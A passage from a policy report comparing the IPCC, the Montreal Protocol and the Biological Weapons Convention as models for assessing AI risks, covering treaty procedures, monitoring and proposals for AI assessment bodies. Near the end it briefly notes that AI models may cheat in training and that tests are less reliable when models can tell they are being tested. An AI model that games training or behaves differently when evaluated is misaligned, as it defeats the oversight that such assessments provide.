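The first assessment, published in August 1990, passes the easier steps of the test of influence. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. The convention's objective, to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, uses a concept central to the report. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, each of the first four assessments is credited with a key role in advancing the UN talks.

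It is harder to say what would have happened without the report. Governments already had a treaty in mind, since the new panel's original task included suggesting elements for a possible convention. The report probably helped them agree sooner that there was a problem to negotiate about. It had much less effect on what they agreed to do. The report calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide at its level at the time would require immediately cutting emissions from human activities by more than 60%, but the convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions.

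### The 2018 report and net zero

The 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C is a stronger case. Governments requested it when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The report found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050.

The clearest evidence that the report made a difference comes from Britain, where the law then required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. Within days, the report had led the government to ask its statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether the target should change. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. Without the report, Britain might have tightened its target eventually, but probably not that year.

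Other countries followed, and by the end of 2021 governments responsible for most of the world's emissions had announced net-zero targets. The report deserves less credit for these targets, because the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, renewable energy was becoming cheap, and young people were protesting in many cities. China and India adopted the concept of net zero but set later dates than the report's, 2060 and 2070 respectively.

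Government approval does not guarantee later political support. Two months after governments approved the 2018 summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal at the UN climate talks to "welcome" the report. The panel's influence on legislators may also be limited. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians, whose predecessors had passed the net-zero law, underestimated how soon global emissions needed to peak.

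In 2019 the world emitted about 54% more greenhouse gases than in 1990, and fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide reached a new record in 2024, when they should have been well on the way to a 45% cut. Emissions might have risen faster without the assessments, but their rise shows that governments can accept a finding, adopt its terms and even write it into law while the problem gets worse. The risks from AI could also keep growing even if an AI assessment achieved as much as the IPCC's have.

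### Yearly indicators between the reports

Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and dozens of other scientists have tried to fill the gap between assessments. Since 2023 they have published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* every year, using methods as close as possible to those of the sixth assessment. They update a short list of figures, such as emissions, human-caused warming, and the remaining carbon budget.

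The carbon budget shows why this is useful. The IPCC estimated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. In their June 2025 edition, Forster and his colleagues put the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The world had emitted only about 200 billion tonnes over those five years, so almost half of the fall came from revised estimates. A planner who subtracted five years of emissions from the IPCC's figure would have expected more than twice as much to be left.

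Governments do not approve these indicators. This is one reason the indicators can appear within months of the year they describe, but it also means that no government has to accept them.

### Disputes over the seventh assessment

Governments also control the IPCC's calendar, and since January 2024 they have been arguing about it. The European Union, small island states and others want the main volumes of the seventh assessment finished in time for a review of the Paris Agreement in 2028. India, China, Saudi Arabia and others want more time, partly because they think a faster schedule would make it harder for scientists in developing countries to take part. Several sessions ended without agreement, including one in Lima in October 2025. Work on the assessment has continued despite this. InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning* lists reviews of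 first drafts from October 2025 and of second drafts from May 2026, with further reviews until 2027.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and the climate convention. American scientists can still contribute, since organisations other than governments may nominate authors. But the American government, which also declined to sign the 2026 Safety Report, will not help approve the next summaries. The United States is withdrawing even though the climate panel gives governments far more control than the Safety Report does.

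### What carries over to AI

Climate scientists have physical laws that connect greenhouse gases to warming, and they can test their models against more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will be able to do after more training, so assessors extend trends and ask experts. The climate data are also largely public, whereas AI developers own the most capable models and much of the evidence about them, which they can withhold from assessors.

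The panel's language of uncertainty would transfer most easily to AI assessments. The Safety Report found "some signs" of weaker demand for early-career workers. It might instead have reported "limited evidence, medium agreement", and a labour minister could then have checked in the next edition whether either had changed. For many AI risks there would be no sound basis for a probability, but the scale does not require one.

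Yearly indicators would also help, though they would be harder to maintain for AI than for climate, because AI models have repeatedly become too capable for existing tests to measure. Whoever ran an AI series would have to introduce harder tests before the old ones stopped working, and run both on the same models for a while to link the results.

Line-by-line approval looks less promising. A government that had approved a sentence on biological risks would find it harder to ignore the subject at the next summit. But many of the same governments left severe risks out of the New Delhi declaration, and they might well remove such a sentence too.

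Bommasani proposes that scientists build consensus without governments. He distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, which researchers and companies do; synthesising it, which he thinks the Safety Report does best; and forming a consensus, which he argued in 2025 that nobody was doing for AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to do the third. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The first topics could be technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of a model count as state of the art, or whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models to regulate.

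Such surveys would be cheap, and with them a legislator would know how many researchers hold a view as well as which view the chair of a report prefers. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI industry funding, and that industry staff attend in large numbers and help to lead it. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That seems optimistic, since a vote on which models to regulate affects a company far more than a decision about one paper. He also repeats Oppenheimer's criticism of consensus, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A search for common ground might therefore leave out the questions on which governments most need advice.

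*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the probability and size of severe harms from AI. Participants particularly liked that the IPCC compares models built by separate groups. A government could have more confidence in the answers from several AI risk models if they were similar despite the models' different assumptions. If the answers differed, the comparison would show which assumptions mattered most. Two models might also disagree about the expected damage but rank safeguards in the same order, which may be all a government needs to choose between those safeguards.

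The participants were warier of the IPCC's institutions. They thought its reliance on consensus had exposed it to political pressure, and that an AI body would face similar pressure from developers and governments that want the risks to look small. They also thought AI risk models would be harder to check than climate models. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for one would defeat the models' purpose. Researchers can still make smaller checks, such as measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the risk model's assumption.

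The workshop did not settle how often to update an AI risk model, but participants generally agreed that a fixed calendar is not enough. New evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should also prompt a revision. The UN Panel responded this way to the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI assessment body could go further by announcing in advance which events would lead it to revise a finding, so that governments and companies could not easily delay the revision.

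## Ozone and biological weapons: assessment with and without a duty to respond

No government has to answer the findings of the International AI Safety Report or the UN Panel, and the Global Dialogue ends with a co-chairs' summary that binds nobody. Two older treaties oblige their members to take account of new science. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Members of the ozone treaty have tightened its limits many times after expert reviews, while members of the weapons treaty have argued for decades about whether to have a standing group of experts.

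A legal duty to respond requires officials to consider an assessment by a set date and decide what to do about it, even if they decide to change nothing. The Montreal Protocol comes close to imposing such a duty. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to take account of science but gives them neither a common assessment nor a simple decision to make.

### How the ozone treaty turns findings into rules

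Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess their controls "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. Because the treaty sets this schedule, nobody has to persuade governments to put the subject on the agenda.

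Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties act on the experts' findings. If the experts conclude that a chemical already on the treaty's list must be phased out sooner, a government can propose a faster schedule at least six months before the parties' next meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they may adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote. University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that the decision is binding on all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it. No parliament has to ratify the decision, and governments that voted against it must also comply.

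The original rule favoured large users of the chemicals, because the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The 1990 amendment, as published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, replaced this with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably discourages any one government from holding out alone.

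The procedure has two limits. It covers only chemicals already on the list, so adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. And although Article 6 obliges the parties to hold a review, Article 2(9) permits but does not require them to tighten the controls afterwards.

### From the findings of 1988 to the London decisions

The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve, by 1998, their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier but had not yet established its cause, and the negotiators deliberately did not take the hole into account.

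In March 1988, before the treaty was in force, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over a broad band of the northern hemisphere, including most of Europe and the United States, had fallen by 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986. The panel also concluded that chlorine from human sources was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. Within two weeks DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

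The first panels under Article 6 reported in 1989. The scientists calculated that even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, atmospheric chlorine would at least double in the next century. They found that repairing the Antarctic damage would require eliminating CFCs and several chemicals the treaty did not cover. The technology experts judged that countries could cut the controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000, far more than the treaty required.

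The parties met in London in June 1990 and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Two years later in Copenhagen they brought the date forward again, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists these adjustments too as binding on all parties. The schedules for industrialised countries, measured against 1986 levels, were:

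| Decision | Interim cuts in the main CFCs | Complete phase-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

At their 1990 London meeting, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used two legal procedures to change it. They adopted the faster CFC schedule as an adjustment on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They also added further chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which required an amendment. The amendment took effect only in August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it.

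The London decision appears to pass the third step of the four-step test of influence, since the parties wrote that they were acting "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". But Article 2(9) requires adjustments to be based on those assessments, so the phrase is partly a formality. The European Community had already agreed in March 1989 to give up CFCs by the end of the century, and some 80 countries endorsed that aim in Helsinki in May, before the panels had finished. The 1988 findings and DuPont's decision therefore probably did more than the formal assessment to make a phase-out politically possible. The assessment's contribution is easier to see in the details, especially the two solvents, whose importance the scientists had calculated.

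### Advice on substitutes

The parties also get regular advice on what can replace the chemicals. In 1990 they merged the technology and economics panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which reports every year through committees on uses such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting. Many of its members are engineers from the industries concerned. When a government wants to keep using a banned chemical, for instance in asthma inhalers, the panel examines whether patients have a workable alternative.

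Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how TEAP gave delegates a first estimate of how much money developing countries would need between 2027 and 2029 to comply with the treaty. In November, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed on 695 million US dollars, of which 360 million was new money. They may have settled on a different sum from the one the experts proposed, but they had to deal with the question at that meeting because the old funding period was about to end.

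A panel full of industry engineers has a conflict of interest. A company has reason to find fault with substitutes that compete with its own, or to report that nothing works if it sells none. TEAP's members give their advice in public and alongside competitors, which offers some protection. They also try to stay out of political choices. According to an Ozone Secretariat draft record, Ashley Woodcock told delegates that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral, but that slow regulation could affect which alternatives were available.

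The panel cannot supply a substitute where none exists. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire suppressant that damages ozone, because nobody has an effective replacement. Airlines still depend on remaining stocks more than three decades after industrialised countries stopped producing halons.

### Parson's account of why this worked

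Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, wrote the most detailed history of the ozone assessments, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He found that most of the assessments before the mid-1980s had little effect on policy. Chemists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and several governments and scientific bodies reviewed the question over the next decade, but their estimates kept changing. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to 2% to 4% in 1984. Governments could find an official review to support nearly any position, and many used one to support their own.

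In 1986, an international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization brought together about 150 scientists from several countries, which made it hard for any delegation to rely on a rival national review. In Parson's account, the assessment helped negotiators by narrowing what they could plausibly dispute, even though the basic theory was already 12 years old. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that an assessment's influence depends partly on the competing information available.

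Parson gives as much weight to the advice on technology. Before 1987, this advice was poor because the people who knew most about substitutes worked for companies that did not want to be regulated, and outsiders lacked the knowledge to contradict them. Once the treaty had set a 50% cut, companies had to find substitutes anyway, and those that shared what they knew could influence the next round of rules. Besides reporting which options existed, the experts on the technology committees then worked on common problems, tested solutions and took them back to their firms, so the parties could tighten the controls again a few years later.

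If Parson is right, copying the assessment panels without the first 50% cut would be a mistake. Industry cooperated after the regulation and partly because of it. But the evidence is a close reading of one history, and other things changed in the same years. The ozone hole frightened the public, and DuPont, a large company, could expect to sell the more expensive substitutes. Nobody can say how fast the parties would have moved with the same science and no technology panel.

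### Checking whether the controls work

The treaty relies on countries to report how much of each chemical they produce and use, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by half since 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter. Countries had reported almost no production for years, so somebody was probably making the chemical illegally.

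A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to two provinces. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. The papers confirming the fall appeared in 2021, about three years after the first published evidence of the increase.

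This success depended partly on where the monitoring stations were. Researchers never located the source of much of the remaining increase, because large parts of the world had no station close enough. The parties discussed new stations again in November 2026, particularly for the global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for the host countries and took no decision.

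The parties faced a similar discrepancy at that meeting over HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can account for. The parties encouraged, but did not require, governments to share emissions estimates based on measurements, and they asked the scientists for further analysis. The treaty's scientists can detect the discrepancy, but they depend on governments for much of the data that would explain it.

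### The latest ozone assessment

The parties' Scientific Assessment Panel had published the Executive Summary of its 2026 edition by November. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full assessment will follow at the end of 2026, and a guide for general readers is due in early 2027. The last complete edition is still the 2022 one. The new edition covers the treaty's chemicals, the state of the ozone layer, and the possible effects of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

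Under the timetable NOAA published, the ozone assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. This cutoff is seven months before the full assessment is due but only about three months before the planned completion of the Executive Summary. The scientists reviewed the summary at a meeting in Geneva in July, without the line-by-line government approval that the climate panel uses. Governments can leave the text to the scientists because they keep full control over the decision that follows.

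The 2022 edition projected that, on current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* recounts. The Antarctic hole was nevertheless the largest in a decade in 2026, after being unusually small in 2025. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes scientists who attribute the 2026 hole to a strong polar vortex, a ring of winds around the cold Antarctic air, and estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. An official who had only the two yearly figures might have wrongly concluded that the treaty had begun to fail.

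The treaty also has a gap. The parties exempted feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that assumption. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), it found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

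The parties already knew of the problem. They had discussed feedstocks in November 2025 and postponed a decision. So even the treaty with the strongest link between assessment and action does not guarantee a quick response, especially where an exemption benefits a growing industry.

### A review without an assessor

Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention called for a conference five years after the treaty came into force, to review how well it was working and to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments". The parties had held nine such conferences by 2022, roughly one every five years.

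The treaty does not say who should assess the science. Governments submit their own papers, and a support unit of a few staff compiles background material. Each delegation then draws its own conclusions. A rich country can send virologists to Geneva, but a small country may send one diplomat who also covers several other treaties.

The ban on biological weapons seldom needs updating. Article I forbids biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It therefore already covers a virus designed with a technique invented next year, and the review conferences have repeatedly confirmed this. The ozone treaty, by contrast, covers only listed chemicals at stated levels, so its members have to keep changing the list to make it effective. The broader ban is better law in one respect, because nobody can evade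 it by inventing something new. But because it is so broad, a scientific finding rarely gives the parties a specific text to accept or reject.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention need to decide how to detect violations, secure laboratories and help countries respond to outbreaks. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts examined 21 possible ways of checking compliance. Negotiators then spent six years on a legally binding protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The United States argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. The parties still have no formal means of checking compliance.

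The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention added more talks about science. Science was a standing item at their yearly meetings from 2012 to 2015, and from 2018 it had its own short expert meeting. Specialists could present new work at these meetings, such as methods for editing genes. But the meetings usually ended with a summary in the chair's name rather than a joint finding, and the chair could not oblige anyone to act on it.

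### The working group of 2022

In December 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group, open to all the treaty's members, to propose ways of strengthening it. The conference also decided in principle to develop two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and advise members, and one to help countries cooperate on the peaceful use of biology. The conference encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

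Delegates largely agreed that they needed scientific advice but disagreed about who should give it. A committee open to experts from every country would look fair but might be as slow and political as the meetings it replaced. A small board could write a coherent report, but most countries would have no expert on it. Delegates spent much of the discussion on a mixture of the two, in which a large group would discuss the evidence and a smaller one would draft the conclusions. This is the same trade-off between legitimacy and speed that Pouget and colleagues described for AI.

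In December 2024 the Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, tried to settle the matter with a package that included both mechanisms and further work on compliance. The group works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop the package, and Russia was reportedly the main obstacle. The meetings in 2025 did not resolve the dispute, and the Convention still had no scientific body at the start of 2026. Any design the group recommends still needs the parties' approval, either at a special conference or at the tenth review conference, due by the end of 2027.

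Older disputes over verification, trade and technology, more than scientific problems, held up the proposal for an advisory body. Many developing countries did not want more oversight without more help, and some governments were unwilling to accept advice on science while others refused to negotiate binding checks. Trust was also very low. In 2022 Russia had accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denied, and had failed to win the UN Security Council's support for an investigation.

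If a follow-up to AISI's virus study showed that novices could carry out the instructions a model had helped them write, that would clearly be a scientific development relevant to the Convention. A government could present the finding in Geneva, but no body there would have the task of judging such evidence for all the members.

### Where AI resembles each case

Legal procedure is only one difference between the two treaties. The parties to the ozone treaty also had a much easier problem.

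| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | General-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can produce the danger | A small number of chemical companies | Any of a large number of laboratories | A few developers at the frontier, many more users of open-weight models |
| Substitutes | Available or close for most uses | None for the research itself | None for capable models, though some safeguards |
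| Independent measurement | Scientists can sample the air | Illegal work can look like legitimate research | Outsiders can test released models but see little before release |
| Pace of change | Decades | Years | Months |
| Military value | Very little | High | High |

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few leading producers. The most capable models come from a few companies, most of them in two countries, so an agreement would initially need to cover few firms. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up, which they have lately done within a few months on cyber tasks.

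AI resembles biology more closely on most other points. The same AI agent can find a software weakness for an owner who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it, much as the same experiment can help a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. Governments also see military advantage in both, which makes them reluctant to open their work to outsiders. AI advances even faster than biology, so a review every four or five years would be of little use for the most advanced systems.

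Chemical companies did not need CFCs as long as they could sell something else that cooled a refrigerator, but AI developers sell capability itself, and some of the danger comes from that same capability. Substitutes may still exist for some risky practices. A company could replace an agent that has broad access to a network with one that can reach only the files it needs, or train a model in a way that gives it less reason to cheat. A panel like TEAP could report every year on which of these measures work, what they cost and which companies already use them. The International AI Safety Report covers some of this, but it does not assess whether a particular rule would be feasible by a particular date.

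AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where every producer's emissions end up and anyone with the right instruments can detect them. Independent tests come closest, but they are less reliable when models can tell they are being tested or testers have limited access. Computing power is more promising to measure because large data centres are hard to hide, but it shows only how much training or use is possible, not what a model can do.

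### How much two cases can support

Nobody can tell from these two treaties alone how much of the difference in results comes from a legal duty to respond, because they differ in almost everything else that might matter, including costs, industries and military interests. Cause may also run the other way, since governments may accept a strong procedure only when they expect its decisions to cost little, as seemed increasingly likely for CFCs.

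Comparisons within one subject are better evidence than comparisons between subjects. For ozone, the London adjustment took effect for everyone in eight months, while the amendment from the same meeting took more than two years to take effect and then bound only some countries. This suggests that a simple procedure speeds up action on which governments already agree. The postponed decision on feedstocks shows that the same procedure does little when they don't agree.

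Chemical weapons are a third case, also a security subject but with a stronger procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a scientific advisory board since 1998, now with 25 members, and its parties can change its lists of chemicals by a simplified procedure. In November 2019 they added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the most strictly controlled list, and the change took effect the following June. A security subject can therefore have both scientific advice and quick legal change. However, governments were responding to a 2018 Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, not to a routine review.

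A duty to respond would probably work best for AI where a rule contains a number or a list that goes out of date. The EU's AI Act already has something similar. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the European Commission has to amend that threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. The European Parliament or the member states can object, but nobody has to renegotiate the law. The EU's scientific panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a particular model, and the Commission may then apply the stricter rules to it. The Act sets no four-yearly deadline for reviewing the threshold like the one in Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, so the Commission largely decides for itself when the number is out of date.
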